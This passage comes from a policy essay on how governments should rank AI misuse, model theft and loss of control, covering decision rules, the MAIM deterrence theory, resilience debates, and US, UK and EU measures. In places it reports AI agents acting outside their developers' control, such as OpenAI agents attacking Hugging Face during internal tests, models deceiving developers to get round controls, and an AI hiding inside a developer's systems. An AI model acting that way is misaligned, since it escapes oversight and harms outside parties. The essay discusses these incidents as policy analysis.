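A minister could therefore defend either decision by picking a rule afterwards that supports it. To prevent this, a government should choose its rule before it sees the results.

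Ignoring probability causes a further problem when the budget covers only one of two emergencies. Suppose that preparation reduces the loss from a moderate emergency from 100 to 40, and the loss from an extreme one from 1,000 to 900, at the same price. If the government prepares for the moderate emergency and the extreme one happens, its regret is 100. If it prepares for the extreme emergency and the moderate one happens, its regret is 60. Minimax regret therefore puts the extreme emergency first, even if it is a million times less likely. In AI policy, the rule would tend to favour preparing for the worst form of loss of control whenever a plan could prevent even a small part of a vast loss.

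Strict minimax regret is a poor way to rank the three emergencies. It is more useful for checking a single decision, because it shows how much a government would lose by being wrong in each direction. Expected cost over a range of probabilities is easier to defend as a way to rank them, since it takes evidence about likelihood into account.

People who disagree about the probability of a threat can still agree to pay for a measure if it is cheap enough. If the preparation in the example cost 2, someone who accepted the panel's 17% for misalignment would pay for it, but someone who accepted 0.35%, the top of the tournament range, would not. If the same protection cost 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.17% and both would pay. Someone who accepted a figure near the bottom of the range, 0.01%, would still refuse.

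### Plausible scenarios and low-regret measures

Governments can also prepare for any scenario that experts consider plausible, without waiting for an estimate of its probability. Wasil and colleagues used plausible scenarios to look for gaps in American preparations. CNAS rejects policies based only on speculative fears, but also rejects waiting for comprehensive evidence, because effective measures take time to develop.

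Plausibility is a reasonable test for deciding which emergencies deserve any planning, but it can't rank misuse, theft and loss of control, because all three pass. The test is also too easy to pass. A story in which five things must go wrong can sound convincing at every step, but if each step has a 50% chance of following the last, the whole story has only a 3.1% chance of happening. In the earlier example, that would be slightly too low to justify preparing.

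Officials can make the test stricter by looking for evidence of each step. Attackers have already used AI agents to break into critical infrastructure, so a serious AI-assisted cyberattack would be a larger version of what has already happened. An AI takeover would require systems with lasting goals of their own, and the evidence for those is weak. This suggests that governments should write detailed response plans for the cyberattack and limit their work on a takeover to monitoring and research until better evidence justifies more.

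Governments can plan some measures now and impose them only if they become necessary. CNAS recommends that the US government plan for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. Writing the plan takes some officials' time, whereas imposing the requirements immediately would burden every developer they covered. If the danger grows, the government can act months sooner than it could without a plan.

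In August 2026, Fist and colleagues of the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, proposed five criteria for low-regret policies on AI:

- target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
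- avoid putting more cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

They wrote the criteria for the risks of AI that automates AI research, in response to employees of AI companies who had called on governments to control the pace of development. They were unsure whether controlling the pace would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that made sense either way and found 23.

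The criteria also work fairly well for the three emergencies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those in models they use only internally. Such reporting would cost little and would also help with ordinary accidents. A power to shut down AI models is harder to justify under the last criterion, unless a court can quickly review its use. Protecting every frontier model against the most determined state would fail on cost, and might put the companies that complied at a disadvantage.

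Low-regret criteria, however, favour measures with everyday benefits, and defences against hackers have more of those than equipment for containing a hostile AI system. A government that used only these criteria would therefore spend more on misuse and theft than on loss of control, whatever the real dangers were. It would also reject some expensive measures that were worth their cost, such as the preparation in the earlier example, which costs 2 but is a good investment if the emergency has a 10% chance of happening. Cheap measures also need staff. If 23 of them each occupied two specialists, a government would need 46, far more than many have.

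Governments should also count the political damage an emergency can cause. Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash against disruption by AI could produce badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres. CNAS compares this to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set back nuclear energy for decades. If preparation makes an overreaction less likely, it has some value even for people who care mainly about the benefits of AI. How much is uncertain, and people who consider a ban on data centres sensible would count it differently.

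### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A common objection to this approach is that a large enough loss can justify spending on any risk, however unlikely. If a catastrophe would destroy $40 quadrillion of value, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth $40 million to avoid. People could then demand money for any disaster they could imagine, and the most extravagant claims would get priority.

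This problem predates the current debate about AI. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about whether a court should stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, discusses a calculation in which the American judge Richard Posner valued each life at only $50,000, because people seem to demand disproportionately little compensation for bearing extremely small risks. The article argues that a life doesn't become less valuable when the danger to it is less likely. It uses $5 million instead, which multiplies the expected loss by 100. With today's population of about eight billion, $5 million per life gives the $40 quadrillion total, and Posner's value gives $400 trillion.

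Shulman and Thornley think governments would be most at risk of doing too much if they treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad. A government that did so might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, even if these lowered the risk only slightly. They argue that voters would never accept this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits spending to what present citizens would pay for their own safety. If each life is valued at $11.8 million, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $3.9 quadrillion, so the US government should spend at most $3.9 million to reduce the chance of them all dying by one in a billion.

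That limit answers only part of the objection, but the overall danger from AI may not be tiny. The low end of the tournament range was a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 that would kill about 800 million people. That is still 80,000 deaths on average, more than enough to justify some precautions if any of them work.

The objection is much stronger against claims about individual measures. Suppose somebody claims that a new hotline would lower the chance of everyone in the United States dying by one in ten million. If that were true, the hotline would be worth about $390 million. But no available evidence could distinguish that reduction from zero, or from an equally small increase, which might happen if the hotline discouraged employees from raising problems with their managers. When officials can't tell whether a measure makes the worst outcome more or less likely, they learn nothing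 by multiplying its supposed effect by a vast loss.

They can guard against such claims by calculating the value of each measure twice, once with human extinction included and once without. Prompt incident reporting keeps much of its value in the second calculation, because it also limits the damage from ordinary break-ins. A refuge in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation loses nearly all its value, since it would save very few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would still allow a government to spend money on refuges, but only as much as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the limit would be $1.65 billion a year.

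## Whether these three should come before other AI governance work

Preparing for misuse, theft and loss of control competes for officials and money with work on discrimination, fraud and monopoly, so governments also have to rank the three against that other work. People who warn publicly about AI rarely say which work should wait. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't compare that risk with biased hiring software, so a signatory could still want the next dollar to go to an equality regulator.

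### Four reasons to put the emergencies first

Some harm can't be undone. A court can compensate a person whom a hiring system rejected unfairly, and a bank can refund a victim of fraud, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give engineered diseases as another example, because they keep spreading after release. They also argue that people may get only one chance to keep control of AI that improves itself. Present harms can be permanent too, since compensation doesn't give a wrongly imprisoned person the lost years back. But a society can replace a biased system with a better one, and it might not get a second attempt after an AI takeover.

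Governments may also have little warning. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems that do AI research without people and make it ten times as fast, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. A law that took two years to pass would then arrive after the equivalent of 20 years of progress at today's pace. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the same paper describes a much slower loss of control, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another until they can't manage without AI. The argument about short warning applies to cyberattacks and a fast loss of control, but hardly to a slow one.

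Private companies can't be relied on to prepare for these three emergencies by themselves, but that is a weak reason to put the emergencies first, because it is also true of most other harm from AI. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave governments high responsibility for nearly all of the 24 AI risks in their study.

The best reason for putting these three first may be the lack of existing institutions. Many countries have data-protection authorities, equality bodies and competition regulators, but nobody whose job is to respond to an AI system that has escaped. The first official hired for that job will probably achieve more than one extra official at a large regulator. This argument favours loss of control over misuse, because police, intelligence agencies and public health laboratories already deal with hackers and biological attacks. It also weakens as the new office grows. The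 four reasons make a good case for creating an emergency capability where a country has none, but a weaker case for giving it all later funding.

### Superintelligence Strategy and its critics

The fullest programme built around these dangers is set out in "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They want governments to treat AI primarily as a matter of national security. By "superintelligence" they mean AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their programme has three parts.

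| Part | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Stop any state from racing alone to superintelligence | Prepare to sabotage a rival's project, make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities |
| Nonproliferation | Keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states | Track advanced chips, protect model weights, detect misuse |
| Competitiveness | Keep the country strong and politically stable | Make chips at home, write legal rules for AI agents, soften the effects of automation |

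Hendrycks and colleagues reject three alternatives. They argue that leaving developers alone would let terrorists obtain weapons. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. They also argue that a single American project to build superintelligence would be visible from space, and that China would probably attack it before it succeeded.

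That last prediction is also the basis of their theory of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival that races ahead either loses control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keeps control and can dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project, first by spying and secret tampering, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. A state that expects such attacks has less reason to race.

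Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the theory into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The first is that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which he considers 70% likely. The second is that China would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the third is that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The inputs are one analyst's judgement, but the theory is demanding because it needs every claim to hold. Even if each were 80% likely, the chance of all three holding would be only about half.

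Delaney reports the objection that deterrence lacks a clear red line. A country can enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seems worth a war, although an unclear limit may still deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals could see each other's progress well enough. A state might overestimate a competitor and attack a harmless project, or underestimate it and act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should make the resulting standoff more stable.

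For most governments the dispute matters little, because they can't credibly threaten American or Chinese data centres. They can still use much of the nonproliferation programme even if the theory of deterrence is wrong. The competitiveness part also covers jobs displaced by automation and the quality of public decision-making, which shows that a national-security approach can include ordinary policy.

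### The case for present harms

When police arrest someone because software matched the wrong face, the harm has already happened and can be established without a forecast. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, although the Lords didn't rule out a catastrophe.

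When harm can be measured, officials can also learn whether their spending works. Suppose a $100 million programme prevents 2% of fraud losses that run to $10 billion a year. It saves $200 million, and officials can introduce it in some regions first and compare the losses, so after five years they would know which measures to drop. To save as much on average, an equally expensive programme against a $100 billion catastrophe would have to lower the annual probability by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody could check whether it had, so officials might still not know which of its measures to drop.

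Supporters of this order also ask who suffers from the delay. The article on the UN compact objects that when wealthy countries treat existential risk as the most important danger, they neglect people in poorer countries whom AI already harms. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya as a more immediate threat. A country that has no frontier developer and whose citizens are losing their savings to scams could reasonably deal with the scams before planning for superintelligence.

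But a government that funds work only on harms it can measure will respond late to any harm that happens for the first time. The three risks also don't divide neatly into present and future. The Lords listed cyberattacks among the near-term risks, so even a ministry that put present harms first would start with some of the work on misuse. It would postpone most work on loss of control, where the institutions are weakest.

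### The case for general resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, their main answer to catastrophic risk. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters worse. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of resilience policy:

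- protection for democratic institutions and civil society;
- the technical and policy skills that good defences require;
- measures that help however AI develops;
- measures that assume people will remain in control of AI.

Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues for strengthening defences rather than restricting access. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions provide a delay of months at most, and a longer delay requires harsher restrictions. Restrictions also depend on a single point of control, which a cheaper way to train models could remove. Defences spread across society work wherever an attack comes from. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA helps stop a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

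Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing, and because companies and governments paid for the work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers could bring down major websites in the internet's early years, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

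They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline arguably did all three. They think extraordinary interventions need a stronger justification, but they don't reject every control on developers. They regard limits on chip exports as modest, and testing a model before its release can give defenders time to prepare.

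Hendrycks and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from many of the same weaknesses. Power and water systems are slow to repair, and developing a cure for a new pathogen can take far longer than releasing it. They therefore want governments to spread technologies that favour defenders, and to restrict those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Both restriction and resilience are needed, since the delay from restriction helps only if defenders use it.

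*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats controlling AI and adapting to it as complements. It takes the spread of an AI capability as given and examines how society can reduce the damage. For a cyberattack on infrastructure, a government can make the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements on prosecuting hackers. It can stop an attempt from succeeding with better defences and shared warnings. If both fail, it can limit the consequences with spare equipment, rapid repairs and compensation. The paper argues against relying on control alone because AI is getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. As costs fall, rules for every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually apply to very small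 developers.

This approach still requires scenarios. Bernardi and colleagues advise planners to choose a particular use or harm and work through the steps that lead to it, because a defence against false election videos does not protect a water plant. General resilience and planning for AI emergencies therefore overlap more than they seem to, and hospital backup power is part of both.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer their account as the median outcome and don't put probabilities on the alternatives. A government could accept it as the most likely future and still prepare for a worse one, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The case for resilience also doesn't depend on their premise that AI is comparable to earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that premise but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because a country facing an abnormal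 technology needs strong defences even more.

Resilience helps least against an AI system that hides inside a developer's own computers. Better-defended hospitals wouldn't reveal it, so somebody still has to monitor the developer. Resilience is also hard to organise because, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government handles poorly, whereas an order to a few companies needs only the executive. This difficulty helps explain why governments turn to restrictions, and it means a resilience programme may deliver less than its supporters promise.

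### The case for structural problems

A third alternative is to start with the conditions that make all three emergencies more likely. If competition pushes developers to release models before they are safe, each new model renews the danger, and an emergency office has to keep dealing with the results. Competition between states can be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in a race would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

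Concentrated power is the other structural concern. Ali points out in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud-computing market and can favour their own partners when allocating computing power. He recommends remedies that American governments once used on railways and other utilities, such as requiring equal treatment of customers and, if necessary, separating parts of a company. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that AI could also weaken older limits on power, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less to fear from a strike.

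The MIT panel gives this order some support. The experts estimated that five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe despite pragmatic mitigations, and three of these were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on individual models can't solve problems that come from markets and the distribution of wealth. They also describe how developers and governments, the two groups that experts hold most responsible, could fail together, because competitive pressure gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

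Deeper causes are not necessarily easier to change, however. Competition cases can take years, and no country can end the US-China rivalry alone. The remedies can also conflict. Opening the market to more developers would reduce concentration but could intensify the race, while letting a few companies coordinate on safety would slow the race but could entrench them. A government that puts "structure" first still has to decide whether it considers concentration or the race the worse problem.

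Rules that make developers pay for the harm they cause avoid part of this conflict. Saeri and colleagues mention liability and compulsory insurance, which would make carelessness more expensive for every competitor. Liability works best for losses that a company can pay. If a disaster would bankrupt a developer many times over, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to make that disaster less severe, so governments would still need emergency plans.

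### What the experts worried about most

If specialists agreed on an order, governments could borrow it. Saeri and colleagues asked every expert on the panel to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them over the next five years. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8%;
- power centralization, 23.5%;
- disinformation and influence, 22.1%;
- dangerous capabilities, 21.6%;
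- loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share the same basic facts, also 21.6%.

If the experts had chosen their top three at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. About twice that share picked "weapons and cyberattacks", but nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out. Even if no expert picked both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", fewer than half picked either one. Misalignment, the closest match to loss of control, isn't among the five, and theft wasn't on the list. The panel therefore doesn't show a consensus that the three emergencies come first.

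The result doesn't establish a rival consensus either. Discrimination wasn't in the top five, and power centralization trailed weapons and cyberattacks by only 3.3 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues describe the answers as dispersed. The question also measured worry rather than the value of spending. Unsafe overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns but 20th by severity, perhaps because people see it more often or because the severity scale missed something that mattered to them.

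### Whether attention is a fixed sum

Critics of the emergency agenda often claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that is already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

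The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group of the largest experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small, statistically insignificant difference in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are therefore good evidence against a large, immediate distraction effect among the public.

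This research didn't cover budgets. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a ministry that spends money on one has less for the other. Reading five headlines may also affect people differently from years of news coverage, and the public doesn't decide which bills a parliament debates. To measure crowding out in government, researchers would have to track staff, money and legislative time before and after a country creates an emergency programme.

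Whether preparing for these three risks takes money from other AI governance work depends on whether the total budget can grow. Suppose a government spends $100 million on AI governance, all of it on present harms. If the budget is fixed and a new emergency office takes $30 million, the older work loses $30 million. If legislators raise the total to $150 million because they fear an emergency, the same office leaves $120 million for the older work, $20 million more than before. The number of experienced specialists is harder to increase, at least within a year or two, so the two sides are most likely to fight over them.

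Concern about one danger can also build support for work on another. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepts that one worry sometimes distracts from another but treats most claims of this as false. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. If they are right, politicians who want money to prepare for emergencies may need to talk about present harms to win voters' support.

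### Shared work and real conflicts

The two sides already agree on several measures. Kapoor and Narayanan name transparency rules, audits and legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems for safety. In May 2026 they noted that the US government had taken no concrete action even on these. Such measures can expose discriminatory models as well as dangerous ones. Better computer security also serves both sides. A government can begin this work without deciding which side is right.

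Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, adds that the argument for treating AI as a normal technology doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. So someone can oppose sweeping emergency powers over AI and still support strict rules on how companies use it.

The aims conflict most over openness. Bernardi and colleagues point out that published weights let outsiders examine a model, help small companies compete and keep power from gathering in a few hands. But published weights also let anyone remove the safeguards. People who put structural problems first will often want more publication than people who put misuse first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a sensible test, which is whether a technology favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. But if an intelligence agency applies this test in secret, its decision may itself concentrate power.

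Leicht expects that pressure to grow, because officials who worry about open weights will then ask whether paying customers could distil a closed model or get round its safeguards. Developers can answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy a security service. He wants to divide the resulting authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. This would slow some decisions, but it would give people who fear surveillance or political abuse a reason to accept security measures.

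Monitoring creates a similar conflict. Checks on customers' identities and requests can reveal an attempt to build a weapon, but they also produce records of what millions of innocent people asked. A government could limit detailed checks to the few functions that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons and require companies to delete other records early. This would catch fewer attackers, though no one knows how many fewer.

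Conflicts also arise within the emergency agenda. Delaney points out that anyone who wants deterrence through sabotage has a reason to oppose level 5 security, the standard meant to keep out a determined leading state. This deterrence depends on rivals being able to see what a project is doing, and if they can't disrupt it with a cyberattack, they may turn to missiles. Anyone who mainly fears theft by a hostile state wants level 5 security. Both can still support enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists.

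## How governments rank the three in practice

Governments rarely publish a ranking of AI emergencies, but an outsider can infer one from which dangers a government names, who leads the response, what duties or plans exist, and what money or staff it has committed. The US federal government has concentrated on cyberattacks. The European Union, China and two US states name a wider range of dangers but leave most of the work to companies.

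### The American order on cyberattacks

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covered all three emergencies in some form. It proposed government tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, work with developers to protect their models from hackers and insiders, and research on controlling AI systems. It also proposed adding AI to federal plans for responding to cyber incidents. But the plan could only recommend actions to agencies, not fund them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, responsible for guidelines that federal agencies use to evaluate AI.

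By June 2026 the list had narrowed. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains six instructions for upgrading defences, all of them about computer security. CISA, for example, had 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and to help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws, check them and distribute repairs. The order also told prosecutors to give priority to people who use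 AI to break into computers.

Most of these are low-regret measures, because a hospital that repairs its software is safer from every kind of hacker. The gaps are in the part about frontier models, which created a classified benchmark that measures only a model's cyber abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

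The order's statement of policy includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Its instructions include no request for developers to guard their weights better, although the government has to protect any model that a company lets it examine. The order doesn't mention biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control.

The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) justified the focus on cyberattacks by pointing to models that can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human help. Test results and real attacks in 2026 support that concern and explain why cyberattacks came first, but they don't explain why a benchmark for frontier models had to leave out everything else.

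The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both helps to write the benchmark and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. Such mistakes might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one pass. The organisation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for income, run the tests and leave the final decision to the NSA. It suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

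### A voluntary review that companies may not be able to refuse

Under the order, developers can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing. Agencies reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the administration still hadn't published it. Outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Anthropic's Fable 5.

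Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. No law required OpenAI to hold back a broad launch, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration cleared the broad launch on about 8 July.

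The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but others reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also describes an involuntary approval system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rules out licensing yet creates the benchmark a licensing system would need. According to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*, OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

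The administration used its strongest powers over AI companies against one danger, the misuse of hacking ability. But two cases in one month don't establish a permanent system, and companies can refuse a request more easily than a licence condition. The unpublished framework may cover more than the order does, but outsiders can't check without the text, and this secrecy also weakens oversight. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

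The review also comes too late to be a good defence against loss of control. The government gets access shortly before a company shares a model, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

### The September accord and Clayton's task force

The next federal measure came closer to that problem. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

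- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models;
- by the same day, the companies announce how they will introduce technical controls on their models;
- by 31 January 2027, they have minimum standards for internal controls;
- by then, they also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The technical controls should ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes the summer's incidents almost exactly. A longer passage from the White House statement, carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), lists cybersecurity and biosecurity among the critical areas. The accord thus includes biology, which the June order left out.

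The accord is limited because the companies hire their own auditors and developers that didn't sign have made no commitment. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", which carries no legal penalty. But outside auditors with access to internal tests would at least be examining the relevant evidence, which the pre-release review doesn't guarantee.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and that its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior defence official. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should arrive around the start of February 2027.

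Clayton is a former financial regulator with no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His present job gives him access to intelligence about foreign hackers and spies, which helps against theft and against misuse by states. It helps him less in judging whether a developer can control its AI agents. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the force must recommend responses to threats including AI-enabled cyberattacks while avoiding overregulation. Clayton has already argued that existing consumer-protection and liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

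Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, described its plans in an October interview. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that the force will check how companies carry out the accord, conduct a full risk assessment and seek contingency funding. Its main focus, however, is holding developers to existing civil and criminal law, not assessing what frontier models can do. A full risk assessment requires knowing what the most advanced systems can do, so the force will have to rely on another agency or on the companies for that information.

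The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The founding memo, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, targets misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The reference to companies could cover some rogue developers. Prosecution is much less suited to loss of control, where AI systems can act without anyone's instruction, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Legal experts have warned that anti-hacking and product-liability laws weren't written for AI models.

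### What California and New York require

US states have gone further than the federal government in imposing legal duties on developers. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which compares the law with others elsewhere, notes that it covers cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that evade their developer's control. Companies must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

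New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical to California's law, but it takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. The fine for a repeat violation can reach $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Both sums are small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, so the laws probably depend more on publicity than on fines.

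California's law also requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. But copying the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the law might not count a theft by a spy who then used the model quietly. The same condition applies to loss of control. Since the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, any duty to report it would probably have depended on a separate clause about models that deceive their developers to get round controls.

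The two laws gave state officials a source of information that federal officials lacked, but a state can't do much about a report of a foreign spy or an AI system spreading across several countries without federal help. Federal law has no matching reporting requirement, though the FRONTIER Act would create one for critical incidents. Congress could also override the state laws, but the president generally can't do so alone.

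### Testing in Britain and duties in the European Union

Britain has put most of its effort into testing. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government said the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, so it ranked security above at least some present harms. AISI also studies loss of control, and its own hacking exercise in July 2026 produced a case of it. The institute has no legal power to demand access to an unreleased model.

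Britain's emergency planners treat AI differently. The 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, a public list of dangers Britain should prepare for, described AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that makes other dangers worse. The register had entries for cyberattacks on infrastructure and for attacks with biological agents, which applied whether or not the attacker used AI, so emergency planning covered these kinds of misuse. Theft of a model and loss of control had no entries of their own. AISI can warn that a system is becoming hard to control, but there is no corresponding entry to trigger a response.

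The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, singles out loss of control as one of four systemic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists the other three as attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to prove in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

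Developers who follow the code sort their models into tiers by ability, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when a model will reach it. These estimates would give authorities some time to prepare. Companies have two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing.

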